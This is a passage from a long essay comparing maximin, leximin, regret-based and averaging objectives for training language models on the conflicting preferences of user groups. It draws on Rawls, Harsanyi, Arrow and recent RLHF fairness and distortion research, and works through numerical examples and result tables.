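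Group 1 has 70% of users and a weight of zero, but if its score fell below 5.25, it would become the worst-off group and gain weight. Maximin ignores any benefit to Group 1 above that level. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), who train a model to follow priorities that the user states in the prompt, note in *Which Preferences to Train On?* that a zero weight can mean that training misses improvements that would harm no one. Suppose training could also produce a worse version of B that gives Group 1 only 6.4 and the other groups the same as before. Blended with E in the same proportions, it gives Group 1 a score of 5.3 instead of 5.75. The new blend is worse for Group 1 and no better for anyone else, but maximin ranks the two equally. Leximin would choose the one with 5.75, and so would a rule that gave the average even a tiny weight alongside the minimum.

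Harsanyi's theorem also ends in a weighted sum, but its weights stay the same whatever the options are. The weights that match maximin depend on what training can produce, so the equivalence does not bring maximin under the theorem. With only A to D available, maximin chooses D, and the weights that support this choice put at least 95% on Group 3. Adding E moves most of the weight to Group 2. A developer therefore could not announce such weights in advance as a statement of how much each group matters.

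Policy E also reduces how much average satisfaction is lost in helping the worst off. Without E, raising the lowest score from 4 to 4.1 meant switching from B to D, a loss of 24 points of average satisfaction for each point gained. With E, raising the lowest score from 4 to 5.25 lowers the average from 6.5 to 5.6, a loss of 0.72 points for each point gained. The objection that maximin sacrifices a lot for very little therefore depends on how many good compromises training can find.

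### Training for leximin

Leximin needs one stage of training for each place in the ranking. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) applies it to models that make predictions about several groups, and counts the group with the highest error as the worst off. *Maximin Relative Improvement*, a 2026 paper on fair learning as a bargaining problem, applies the same stages to each group's relative improvement instead, so a developer still has to decide which quantity to compare.

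The stages are fragile when a developer only has estimates. Diana and colleagues imagine two models and three groups. The first model has errors of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for the three groups, and the second has errors of 0.5 + 2α, 0 and 0.5, where α is a tiny positive number. Exact leximin picks the first model, because any blend that includes the second raises Group 1's error above 0.5. If the developer overestimates the lowest achievable maximum error as 0.5 + α, an even blend of the two models is also allowed. Its errors are 0.5 + α, 0.25 and 0.25, and the next stage selects it because it lowers the second-highest error from 0.5 to 0.25. An overestimate of α, however small, therefore raises Group 3's error from 0 to 0.25.

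Diana and colleagues respond by defining an approximate version of leximin that allows for small errors at each stage and their effects on later stages. They also give algorithms that find such solutions, and show that a solution for a large enough sample will hold approximately for the whole population. A limit on the second-highest error is awkward to optimise directly because which group is second-highest keeps changing, so they instead limit the total error of every pair of groups, then every set of three, and so on. This makes the mathematics manageable, but Group 3's treatment may still depend on differences too small to measure.

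Even plain maximin has the same weakness when choosing between B and D, whose lowest scores are 4 and 4.1. If the developer's estimates are off by only 0.2, which seems optimistic for a reward model, chance may determine whether the developer picks B, which averages 6.5, or D, which averages 4.1. The average criterion is much less sensitive to such errors here, because an error of 0.2 in every score can change an average by at most 0.2.

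### What the minimum has cost

In simple settings, the trade-off between average and minimum reward matches theory. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (2025) describes a simulated agent that moves around a graph whose points reward different groups. When trained only to maximise total reward, the agent went to a point that benefited one group and stayed there. When the researchers required a minimum average reward for every group, the agent met it within a few rounds of training. As they raised the minimum, total reward fell and the groups' rewards moved closer together until they were equal.

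Results for language models are less clear. In *MINT*, Tu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) sampled eight candidate replies at each point in a set of emotional-support conversations and scored each for practical help and emotional warmth. They trained the model to prefer the candidate whose weaker score was highest. On 406 held-out turns, the average score rose from 0.53 before this training to 0.72 after it for practical help, and from 0.47 to 0.71 for warmth. The weaker of the two scores rose on average from 0.37 to 0.64. But the scores measure two qualities that a single reply can easily combine. When users want opposite things, there is less room to improve replies for all of them.

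Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, trained models on the same group rewards under different rules, a comparison missing from Chakraborty and colleagues' tests. The models answered multiple-choice survey questions, and each group's reward measured how closely an answer matched that group's predicted opinions. One rule averaged the groups' rewards, weighting every group equally whatever its size. Another used only the lowest group reward. The third, an adaptive rule they designed, gives more weight to groups that have done badly over recent training steps but always gives every group some weight. If one group's recent score is 0.1 lower than another's, the lower-scoring group gets about 2.7 times as much weight.

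The next table shows the results when the models ranked the answers from most to least preferred. Each cell gives the mean group score, then the lowest, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Groups and model | Average rule | Minimum rule | Adaptive rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, Gemma-2-2B | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| Countries, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
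| Countries, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.442 / 0.429 |
| US groups, Gemma-2-2B | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
| US groups, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |
| US groups, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.424 / 0.210 | 0.428 / 0.237 | 0.450 / 0.230 |

The minimum rule gave a higher minimum than the average rule in all six cases. It also gave a higher mean in three of them, but a lower mean in the other three. With Llama on the country survey, the mean was 0.075 lower and the minimum 0.014 higher, a loss of about 5.4 points in the mean for each point gained in the minimum. For the US groups, this ratio was about 1.7 with Llama and 6 with Gemma, though Gemma's gain of 0.003 in the minimum is so small that the ratio means little.

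When the models instead had to give the proportion of a group choosing each answer, the minimum rule often did not raise the minimum. For Gemma and Llama, the two rules scored within 0.013 of each other on both measures, and the minimum rule had the lower minimum in three of the four cases. For Qwen on the country survey, the minimum rule did better by about 0.08 on both measures.

These figures can't be an accurate measure of how much maximin lowers the mean. The adaptive rule produced a higher mean than the average rule in five of the six ranking cases, which would have been impossible if training under the average rule had found the policy with the highest mean. The differences between the columns therefore partly reflect how well each rule guides training. The clearest example is Llama on the country survey, where training under the minimum rule in this stage lowered the mean from 0.461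 to 0.451 and left the worst-off group slightly worse off, with the minimum falling from 0.450 to 0.431. The adaptive rule may do better simply because training under it uses every group at every step.

Part of the trouble may be that Srewa and colleagues apply the minimum rule to each answer separately, which judges each answer by the group it suits least. Maximin, as defined earlier, averages each group's satisfaction over all prompts before comparing groups. The two methods can give different results. In Tu and colleagues' figures from before training, the lower of the two qualities' average scores was 0.47, but the average of each reply's lower score was 0.37, because the weaker quality varied from reply to reply.

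Taking the lowest group score for each reply can favor a different policy than averaging each group's scores first. Suppose one policy's replies to two prompts score 9 and 3 with one group, and 3 and 9 with another. Both groups average 6, but the lowest score on each prompt is 3, so a rule that takes the minimum reply by reply would prefer a policy that scores 4 with both groups on both prompts. Letting groups take turns getting the reply they prefer is one of the easiest compromises for an assistant that answers many prompts. A developer who wants to allow this should average each group's scores over many prompts before looking for the lowest.

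## Whether preference data can show which group is worst off

Finding the lowest group score, whether reply by reply or over many prompts, requires assuming that a 4 means the same for one group as for another. In the 1970s economists worked out what assumptions each criterion requires about comparisons between people, and Arrow concluded that maximin requires weaker ones than the average does. With the data that developers usually collect, maximin requires stronger assumptions than the average.

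### What each criterion has to compare

Arrow began by arguing that even one person's satisfaction is hard to measure, because our evidence is people's choices, which show only how they rank the options. If a user picks short replies over middling ones and middling ones over long ones, utilities of 3, 2 and 1 fit those choices, but so do 100, 2 and 1. Arrow therefore found it hard to say what a sum of utilities means. Maximin also requires comparing people, but only to find who is worse off, not by how much, so Arrow called Rawls's system "epistemologically less demanding".

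Sen concluded that if only units of welfare are comparable between people, we cannot say who is worse off, so we cannot state maximin or leximin. If only levels are comparable, we cannot state the average criterion. The criteria can therefore conflict only if both levels and units are comparable.

d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, turned this into a pair of theorems. They considered rules that rank options by people's scores and meet three conditions familiar from the derivation of leximin: the Pareto principle, anonymity, and independence, which here means that the ranking of two options depends only on the scores under those two. They then specified which changes to the scores must leave the ranking alone.

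If only units are comparable, adding a different constant to each person's scores must not change how the policies rank. The only rule left is to add up the scores. For example, one user from Group 1 scores 9 under policy A and 7 under policy B, and one from Group 3 scores 2 and 4. Subtracting 7 from both of the first user's scores and 2 from both of the second's leaves them with 2 and 0 under A, and 0 and 2 under B. By anonymity the policies now tie, so they must also have tied before the subtraction, when both totals were 11. Any two options with equal totals tie for the same reason, and the Pareto principle then ranks higher totals first.

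If only levels are comparable, applying the same increasing function to everyone's scores must make no difference to the rule's choice. Suppose two users prefer different policies, and one of them is worse off than the other under both. An increasing function can stretch or shrink the gaps between their four scores without changing their order. The rule must therefore settle all such conflicts in the same way, whether the worse-off user gains a little and the other loses a lot or the reverse. A rule that always favours the worse-off user is leximin, and one that always favours the better-off user is leximax.

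The second theorem also requires that people who are indifferent among the options have no influence on the ranking, and that the rule isn't leximax. The average criterion meets both conditions too, so the two lists of axioms differ only in which comparisons they allow.

Without any comparisons between people, Arrow's impossibility theorem implies that a rule meeting independence and the Pareto principle must always follow the strict preferences of one particular person. Knowing the relative sizes of each person's own gains doesn't help, because d'Aspremont and Gevers show that under independence this information adds nothing to knowing the order of each person's preferences. They also disagree that leximin is easier to apply. In their view, once we allow comparisons between people, any difference in how hard it is to get the information is illusory.

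### What choices between replies reveal

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same number to the scores of all replies to a prompt doesn't change its predictions. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in their survey of training methods, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, that direct preference optimisation relies on this to cancel a term shared by all replies to a prompt.

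With a separate reward model rᵢ for each group, the data therefore fit

rᵢ(x, y) and rᵢ(x, y) + cᵢ(x)

equally well, for any constants cᵢ(x) that depend on the group and the prompt. Averaged over prompts, these constants add the same amount to a group's score under every policy. The data can show how much better off Group 3 is under B than under A, but not how well off it is under either. This is Sen's unit comparability, the case in which maximin cannot be stated.

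Suppose we add 6 to all of Group 3's scores. Policy A now gives the groups 9, 6 and 8, and B gives them 7, 6 and 10. Group 3's choices would look the same. If each policy always gave one fixed reply to a prompt, a member of Group 3 would prefer D's reply to A's about 89% of the time, whether the scores were 4.1 and 2 or 10.1 and 8. Every policy's average rises by 0.6, so A's is still higher than B's, at 8.3 to 7.1. But the lowest score under both A and B is now Group 2's 6, so leximin compares their second-lowest scores, which are 8 under A and 7 under B. Of the four policies, leximin now chooses A instead of D.

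A trained reward model produces definite numbers, so a developer can always compute which group has the lowest score. But each model's zero point depends on details such as how its training started, so the group with the lowest score may be lowest by accident. Taking the minimum separately for each prompt makes this problem worse, because the developer must then set a zero point for each group on every prompt.

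Zhong and colleagues find that errors shrink equally fast under the average and maximin objectives as data accumulate, and conclude that the choice between them is mainly about the social criterion. That result concerns random error, but more comparisons would not help to find the missing constants.

Comparing units across users also requires an assumption. Halpern and colleagues describe the Bradley–Terry model as one in which people judge each reply by its score plus a random error, then pick the one that seems better. The usual formula for fitting the model treats these errors as equally large for everyone. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) states this assumption explicitly, giving all users the same parameter for how closely their choices follow their utilities.

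The assumption that errors are the same size in every group could easily fail. Suppose two groups both like short replies two points better than thorough ones, but members of the second group read in a hurry and make errors twice as large. The first group picks the short reply 88% of the time and the second 73%. The fitted scores then put the short reply two points ahead for the first group but only one point ahead for the second, so the average gives the hurried group half the weight it should have. If error sizes could differ between groups in any way, the groups' units would not be comparable and Arrow's impossibility theorem would apply.

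Moderate differences in noise between groups would often have little effect on a comparison of averages. A beats B on average unless a point for Group 3 is really worth more than seven times a point for Group 1. A developer who prefers A for its higher average therefore needs only a rough idea of how carefully each group compares replies. Maximin depends on how well off each group is, which the choice data don't show even roughly.

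*The Sign Estimator* cites Harsanyi's theorem in support of its averaging objective. In a note, it acknowledges another difference between them, which is that its utilities are for outcomes that are certain, while Harsanyi's are for gambles.

### Choosing a zero point

One remedy is to measure every group's satisfaction from an agreed zero point. The next table gives each policy's lowest group score under several choices of zero point.

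| How the zero is set | A | B | C | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4.1 | D |
| 6 added to Group 3 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4.1 | A (by leximin) |
| Gain over policy A | 0 | −2 | −5 | −4.9 | A |
| Gain over policy C | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | D |
| Shortfall from the group's best policy | −2.1 | −2 | −5 | −4.9 | B |
| Each group's scores rescaled from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.02 | B |

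Adding a constant to any group's scores would not change the last four rows, so a developer could calculate them from comparisons. These rows still lead to three different policies.

Measuring gains over an existing policy suits a developer who wants to promise that no group will lose from an update. Nash's theory of bargaining similarly measures gains from what people would have if they failed to agree. But the developer then keeps the existing policy unless another makes every group better off. With A as the baseline, the two points that Group 3 would gain from B can't justify the switch, because Group 1 would lose two. The method also gives no priority to a group that the old assistant served badly. The win rates that Chakraborty and colleagues reported for MaxMin-RLHF have the same limitation. They compare each trained model with the original, so they show how much each group gained from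 training but not which group ended up worse off.

Regret, which gives the fifth row with its sign reversed, uses a different baseline for each group:

regretᵢ(π) = (highest score any available policy gives group i) − sᵢ(π)

The best available scores are 9 for Group 1, 6 for Group 2 and 4.1 for Group 3. Policy A therefore leaves Group 3 with a regret of 2.1, B leaves Group 1 with 2, and D leaves Group 1 with 4.9. B narrowly has the smallest maximum regret. If training can produce blends, a nearly even mix of A and B lowers the maximum regret to 1.05.

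Minimising the largest regret seems the most attractive of these methods, since every group gives up something and the method limits how much. But the result depends on policies nobody chooses. Suppose training could also produce policy E from the previous section, which gives the groups scores of 2, 3 and 9. Group 3's best available score is now 9, so its regret under B rises from 0.1 to 5. D now has the smallest maximum regret, at 4.9, so the choice moves from B to D although no group's score under either policy has changed. One could defend this by saying that Group 3 has a stronger complaint once we know how well an assistant could serve it. But the developer would have to find the best policy for each group before choosing one for all of them, and could change the result by deciding which policies to consider.

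Some oddity of this kind is hard to avoid. D'Aspremont and Gevers proved in their first theorem that the average criterion is the only rule that meets their three conditions using only comparable units. Minimising regret also uses only comparable units, so it must break one of the conditions, which is independence.

A group can also be badly off and have no regret, because regret measures how far the group's score falls below the best score any allowed policy could give it. Suppose an assistant handles one group's language poorly, and no policy within the KL limit could raise the group's score above 2. A policy that gives the group a score of 2 leaves it with no regret, although it may be the worst-off group by any ordinary standard.

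Each group's scores can be rescaled so that its worst available policy counts as 0 and its best as 1. This has the advantage of not requiring equal noise across groups, but a group that hardly cares which policy it gets then counts as much as one that cares a great deal. In their later survey, d'Aspremont and Gevers report Arrow's objection that adding an option everyone considers the worst could change the ranking of the top options. They think the objection loses its force if each person's scale starts from the worst outcome imaginable for that person.

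For an assistant, a blank reply might serve as a common zero. The developer would have to assume that a blank reply is equally bad for everyone, which seems more plausible than assuming the same about policy A. But people would nearly always prefer a real reply. In a thousand comparisons, the blank would win about seven times against a reply five points better and about once against a reply seven points better. A few careless answers would be enough to hide that difference.

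### Asking people how satisfied they are

A developer could instead ask users to rate their satisfaction. Brodkey and colleagues used people's ratings of four coffees to measure how well their method served them. Ratings give some information about how satisfied each person is, which choices between replies cannot provide. But averaging ratings assumes that an extra point means the same gain for everyone, and looking for the lowest rating assumes that everyone who gives a 4 is equally satisfied. Some people rarely give anything below a 7, and if such habits differ between groups, the group with the lowest ratings may just be rating more strictly.

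Other signals have similar problems. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses indirect signs of how strongly people prefer a reply, such as response time, because asking them directly takes extra effort and people find the strength of a preference hard to judge. People tend to choose faster when their preference is stronger, but some people are faster than others in general, so the method ranks comparisons by speed only within similar sets, for instance those made by the same person. In simulations with invented response times, it matched the accuracy of a standard reward model with 61% to 83% of the data. The method helps to show which of one person's preferences are stronger, but it cannot show whether one person's preference is stronger than another's, because it deliberately avoids comparing speeds across people.

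Arrow suggested a more direct source of comparisons, which he called extended sympathy. We ask someone whether it is better to be themselves in one situation or another person in a different one. A developer could describe the groups to an advisory panel and ask whether they would rather be a member of Group 3 under policy A or a member of Group 1 under policy D. The answers would be judgements about levels, which maximin needs. Harsanyi expected people to agree on such questions once they set aside their personal characteristics, but d'Aspremont and Gevers leave readers to decide whether this is realistic. If the panel disagreed, the developer would have to combine its members' judgements and would again face the problem of conflicting preferences.

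Some followers of Rawls prefer to compare people by their primary goods rather than their satisfaction. Arrow replied that if a single measure of these goods made the comparisons maximin needs possible, we could also use it to calculate an average.

### Whether the data reveal the average

If the developer knows the groups, has plenty of comparisons from each and can assume equal noise, the estimated score differences are enough to rank policies by average score. But ordinary training pools everyone's comparisons, and how often a reply wins in a mixed population doesn't determine people's average satisfaction with it.

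Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much this can reduce average satisfaction. In their model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every reply and chooses between replies by the Bradley–Terry formula, with differences in utility multiplied by a number κ. The value of κ is the same for all users and determines how closely their choices follow their utilities. They define distortion as the highest average utility any allowed policy could achieve, divided by the average utility the trained policy achieves, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 means that training always finds an allowed policy with the highest average utility.

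Some loss is unavoidable even with unlimited data. Suppose κ is 10 and 32% of users give one special reply a utility of 1 and all other replies 0. The other 68% give the special reply 0 and every other reply 0.1. The minority almost always picks the special reply and the majority picks it 27% of the time, so it wins about half of its comparisons (0.32 + 0.68 × 0.27). Any two of the other replies also split their comparisons evenly. If each user provides one comparison, the data look like fair coin tosses whichever reply is special, so no method can identify it, even though its average utility is 0.32 and that of each other reply is 0.07.

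Strong preferences affect choices less than in proportion to their strength. The minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's, but the minority picks its favoured reply nearly 100% of the time, compared with 73% for the majority. The problem is worse when choices are very reliable, because if someone always picks the better reply, their choices don't show how much better it is.

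Gölz and colleagues recommend an alternative to RLHF called Nash learning. It uses no reward model, and looks for a policy that no other allowed policy beats in more than half of pooled comparisons, much as Zhong and colleagues proposed for circular preferences. Let P₁ be the chance of picking a reply worth 1 over a reply worth 0. The shape of the choice curve implies that, for replies with utilities u and v,

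P(first preferred) − ½ ≤ (κ/4)u − (P₁ − ½)v

The Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons with the policy that has the highest average. If we let the Nash policy supply the first reply, the left side therefore averages at least zero, and so does the right side. Rearranging gives

distortion ≤ κ / (4(P₁ − ½))

which equals the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee when each user provides one comparison. RLHF has a weaker guarantee. Without a KL limit, its distortion is at most the square of this figure.

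| κ | Chance of picking a reply worth 1 over one worth 0 | Nash learning | RLHF without a KL limit, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

With a KL limit, Nash learning keeps its guarantee, but the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with κ. Gölz and colleagues use a construction with three replies. Suppose κ is 5 and 97% of users value reply a at 0.2, reply b at 0 and reply c at 1, while the other 3% value only reply b, at 1. Almost every comparison in the data involves reply c, so the rewards for replies a and b depend on how often each beats it. Reply b wins 3.6% of these comparisons, because of the minority who value it, and reply a wins 3.2%, so reply b gets the higher reward. If the starting policy almost never produces reply c, the KL limit prevents training from shifting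 to it. Training then settles on reply b, which has an average utility of 0.03, although reply a would have given 0.19. If κ is 10 and the majority value reply a at 0.1, a minority of 0.02% is enough to cause the same mistake, and reply a is then about 500 times as good as reply b on average.

These failures depend on comparing replies that the assistant would hardly ever give. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 response by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, analyses RLHF with a cap on extreme rewards. It shows that, in a representative case, this method's distortion grows roughly in proportion to κB, where B bounds the mismatch between the replies people compared and the replies the starting policy produces. If no reply is more than ten times as likely in one as in the other, B is about 2.3. With no mismatch, RLHF achieves the best possible distortion up to a constant factor. The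 paper's summary for general readers concludes that disagreement among users doesn't usually make RLHF fail.

This is reassuring for developers who collect comparisons of their current model's replies, but less so for those who reuse comparisons of another model's replies. Even without a mismatch, coming close to the best possible distortion is a weak guarantee when κ is large, since the best possible distortion at κ = 10 is already 5. These are worst cases, though, and most populations are not designed to make the method fail.

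Distortion is a ratio, so it depends on where zero is. Policy A's average is 1.18 times B's on the original scale, but only 1.07 times B's if we add 10 to every score. Gölz and colleagues' bounds therefore rely on giving every user a scale from 0 to 1. Ranking policies by their average does not depend on where zero is, though.

### What pooled comparisons hide

Pooled data may not even show that there are distinct groups. Suppose users comparing two replies choose each one half the time. They might be split into two equal groups with firm and opposite preferences, or they might all be indifferent and choose at random. Always giving the same reply would leave half the users with the one they dislike in the first case, but would leave nobody worse off in the second.

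*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines this problem for anonymous comparisons in which people must pick one of two replies. Some people may have no strict preference, or may find the replies impossible to compare, but the data still record a choice. The paper proves that such data cannot separate these kinds of disagreement, even with a better method of estimation. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) cites a related result by Shirali and colleagues that pooled RLHF differs from a simple average of people's choice probabilities by a term that depends on how much their preferences vary.

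Raheja and Pochhi report a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise comparisons cannot identify hidden types of annotator, and that the developer needs rankings of at least three replies. MaxMin-RLHF sorted 60 simulated annotators correctly using only pairwise choices, but its developers knew which choices came from the same annotator. Gölz and colleagues observe that several comparisons by one user can carry extra information, because the answers together may reveal what kind of user they are.

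Developers can also collect better data. Letting people say they have no preference would separate some of the indifferent users from those with firm views. Asking the same person to compare the same pair twice would also help, because someone with a firm preference should give the same answer both times, while someone choosing at random would do so only half the time. The two comparisons would have to be far enough apart that people don't just repeat an answer they remember.

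## Small gains for the worst off against large losses for others

Most critics would reject maximin even if a developer had perfect data on how satisfied each group was, because it allows a tiny benefit to the worst-off group to outweigh almost any loss to everyone else.

### The counterexamples

Arrow imagined medical procedures that keep people barely alive, with little satisfaction, and cost so much that they reduce the rest of the population to poverty. Maximin would apparently require society to adopt them.

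Harsanyi's 1975 critique contains two similar cases. In the first, a doctor has two patients with pneumonia but only enough antibiotic for one. One is otherwise healthy and would recover with the drug, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. It is common sense to treat the first patient, but under maximin the drug goes to the second, whom Harsanyi counted as worse off. In the second case, a society has met everyone's material needs and has some resources left over. It could teach higher mathematics to someone with exceptional talent and a passion for the subject, or give extra training to someone with a severe intellectual disability, who would make only trivial progress. Under maximin, the resources again go to the second person.

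A trade-off much like the one in the education case can arise with an assistant. Suppose one group of users struggles with any explanation of statistics. Limiting every explanation to two simple sentences might help them slightly, but it would leave students and researchers with almost nothing they could use.

The choice between policies B and D has the same structure. B gives the three groups scores of 7, 6 and 4, and D gives all of them 4.1. For every thousand users, moving from B to D gives 100 people 0.1 points each, or 10 points in total. Another 700 people lose 2.9 points each and 200 lose 1.9 each, or 2,410 points in total. Maximin and leximin both rank D above B.

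Sen complained that leximin ignores how much people lose and how many of them lose, and both complaints apply here. If Group 3 shrank to one user in a million, leximin would still choose D, and the other 999,999 would each lose at least 1.9 points so that one person could gain 0.1. Limiting priority for the worse off to conflicts between two people would not prevent this, as the steps from B to D in the derivation of leximin showed.

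Some people think we shouldn't add up losses that fall on different people, so they would give no weight to the figure of 2,410. They would compare one person's loss with one person's gain. D does badly on that comparison too, because each member of Group 1 loses 29 times as much as each member of Group 3 gains. Between A and B, the individual gains and losses are equal, and the only objection to B is that more people lose than gain. A developer can therefore reject D because of the size of the losses and still prefer B to A.

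### When fortunes rise together

Rawls himself wrote that it seems extraordinary for the justice of giving the better off another billion dollars to depend on whether the worst off gain or lose a penny. He compared this with a familiar problem in using maximin to choose under uncertainty. Suppose one decision pays either 0 or n, and another pays either 1/n or 1. Maximin ranks the second higher for every n, because 1/n is always more than 0, but Rawls agreed that choosing it becomes irrational once n is large enough. If the payoffs are instead the scores of two groups on a ten-point scale, n can't exceed 10, but at n = 10 maximin already ranks scores of 0.1 and 1 above scores of 0 and 10.

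Rawls answered that such cases cannot arise in practice. He argued that in a society that also guarantees equal liberties and fair opportunity, the higher rewards of the better off benefit everyone by paying for training or helping to organise production, and a growing supply of educated people keeps those rewards from becoming extreme. He also thought people's prospects would often be linked. Prospects are "chain-connected" if whatever raises the lowest position also raises those in between, and "close-knit" if nobody's prospects can change without changing everybody else's.

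Arrow thought it was easy to find changes that help the rich at the expense of the poor, such as cutting both top income tax rates and welfare payments. He added that even perfect equality of opportunity would leave inequalities due to inheritance and luck, and that people's interests diverge once there are inequalities. His more damaging reply was that if everyone's satisfaction rises and falls together, maximin and utilitarianism recommend the same policies, so Rawls's defence removes the difference between his principle and the one he was attacking.

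This second reply assumes more harmony than Rawls claimed. He accepted that average prospects might keep rising after those of the worst off began to fall. For example, higher rewards for entrepreneurs might raise workers' incomes up to some point and lower them after that. The two criteria agree up to that point but may conflict beyond it, and Rawls then has to show that entrepreneurs would never gain a great deal from a small loss to workers. He later argued that if they did, the government could tax part of the gain and transfer it to the workers, which a developer cannot do.

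An assistant's users do gain together in some respects. People who like short replies and people who like long ones both benefit when the assistant understands questions better or makes fewer mistakes. The move from C to D is an improvement of this kind. Both criteria favour such improvements, so a developer doesn't need to choose between the criteria to make them. The choice matters in disputes such as the one over length, where one side gains at the other's expense, and Rawls's first defence doesn't cover those.

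The defence also relies on facts in a way that Rawls distrusted when utilitarians did it. Critics of utilitarianism say that it could justify slavery, and utilitarians reply that slavery would never produce the most happiness. Rawls accepted that principles of justice may depend on general facts about society, but he thought it safer to write basic liberties into the principles than to rely on uncertain calculations. One could similarly argue that it is safer to write a limit on large losses for small gains into the principle than to rely on the facts to prevent them. A developer can at least use group scores to check whether training for the lowest score has made most users much less satisfied and the worst-off group only slightly more satisfied, provided the scores measure satisfaction well enough.

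### Large-scale and small-scale questions

Rawls's second defence, in his 1974 paper on maximin, was that the criterion applied to large-scale questions, not to how a doctor should treat patients or a university its students. Those cases, he said, presumably need other principles. Arrow had noted the same restriction in Rawls's book, where the principles are for choosing social institutions, not for judging each allocation separately.

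Harsanyi replied in a postscript to his 1975 critique that his cases did not depend on scale. We can replace the doctor with two patients by a country deciding whether its health service should give priority to the patients who would benefit most or to those who are most seriously ill. That decision affects many thousands of people, and the objection to maximin is the same. The education case can likewise become a question of how a country should divide its spending between gifted and disadvantaged children. Harsanyi also found it strange that a fundamental moral principle should depend on how many people a decision affects.

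Rawls later called these objections forceful and admitted that he lacked the space to answer them adequately. But he said that the number of people was not the only thing that mattered. His principle was one of several that applied to a society's basic institutions, and he did not find its implications implausible in normal cases when it was limited to that role.

A training objective is large-scale, because the developer applies one rule to a vast number of conversations, and its effects on a user are connected. Part of Rawls's reply to Edgeworth was that gains and losses even out only over decisions that are more or less independent. His example was that ending a country's tariffs on imported food may permanently change the relative positions of landowners and industrial workers. An assistant's replies are not independent either, because one policy produces them all, so a user who dislikes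 the policy's habits will encounter them repeatedly.

In other respects, training looks more like the small-scale questions that Rawls set aside. The Prindle Institute (2026), an ethics centre, questions whether algorithms can be fair at all, citing his focus on the basic structure of society. Philosophers disagree about whether private companies are part of that structure.

In his later work, Rawls distinguished the question of how to organise fair cooperation over time from what he called allocative justice, which is how to divide a given stock of goods among people whose preferences we know and who did nothing to produce it. He rejected allocative justice as a model of social justice, but it describes the developer's problem rather well. The developer estimates what each group of users likes and divides a limited capacity to please them, and the users mostly have no dealings with one another.

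So a training objective applies as widely as a large-scale rule, but it answers a question about allocation. If we treat it as an allocation, Rawls's restriction means that maximin was never meant for it, so a developer who wants to use maximin needs a different argument. Harsanyi's enlarged cases count against maximin if we treat the objective as a large-scale rule.

### One prompt at a time or all prompts together

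A developer can look for the worst-off group on either scale. Write sᵢ(x) for group i's satisfaction with the policy's reply to prompt x. Maximin as defined earlier raises

min over i of E[sᵢ(x)]

where E is the average over prompts. This is the overall average of whichever group has the lowest one. The alternative is to find the lowest group score on each prompt and raise the average of those:

E[min over i of sᵢ(x)]

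The second quantity can never be higher than the first, because the lowest score on any prompt is at most the score that the group that is worst off overall gets on that prompt.

The prompt-by-prompt version can stop groups from taking turns at getting the reply they prefer, and it can also be worse for the worst-off group. Suppose half of the users like short replies and half like thorough ones. The first prompt is a simple factual question to which every sensible reply is short, which scores 8 with the first group and 2 with the second. The assistant can answer the second prompt with a medium-length reply, which scores 5 with both groups, or a thorough one, which scores 3 with the first group and 7 with the second.

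| Reply to the second prompt | Users who like short replies | Users who like thorough replies | Average of each prompt's lowest score | Lower of the two groups' averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 8 and 5 (average 6.5) | 2 and 5 (average 3.5) | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Thorough | 8 and 3 (average 5.5) | 2 and 7 (average 4.5) | 2.5 | 4.5 |

The prompt-by-prompt objective favours the medium reply because it scores the second prompt without regard to the first. Maximin over all prompts favours the thorough reply, which makes up for the reply to the first prompt. The average over all users is 5 either way, so the worst-off group's gain doesn't lower it here.

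Paseau and Saunders (2015) point out in *Fairness and Aggregation* that two unfair distributions sometimes cancel out, and that two fair distributions may be unfair when combined. It therefore matters whether we judge transactions one by one or only by their overall result.

The same problem arises when we consider an assistant alongside the rest of its users' lives. *If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) and the forum post *Towards Just AI Systems* both warn that applying Rawls's principle within each system does not secure it for society as a whole. The first is a reply to an article about this limitation. If the table's two prompts were two services, and the first served one group badly, a second that pleased both groups equally would look fair on its own but leave that group worse off overall. A developer who chooses D therefore cannot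 justify the majority's losses by claiming to help the worst-off people in society, because Group 3 may be well off in every other respect.

Averaging over all prompts also has a weakness, since many good replies can make up for one terrible reply. A group that scores 8 on 999 prompts and 0 on one averages 7.992. That is fine if the zero was for an overlong recipe, but not if it was for a reply to someone describing the symptoms of a heart attack. A developer could set a minimum standard for every reply in an emergency and use averages for the rest.

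### How much is at stake

Arrow's example is shocking partly because the people who lose end up in poverty. In a dispute about style, the people who lose under D only get replies they like less, and nobody scores below 4.1, so choosing D would be wasteful but not cruel. But the low stakes weaken the case for D too, because Group 3 has no urgent need for its extra tenth of a point.

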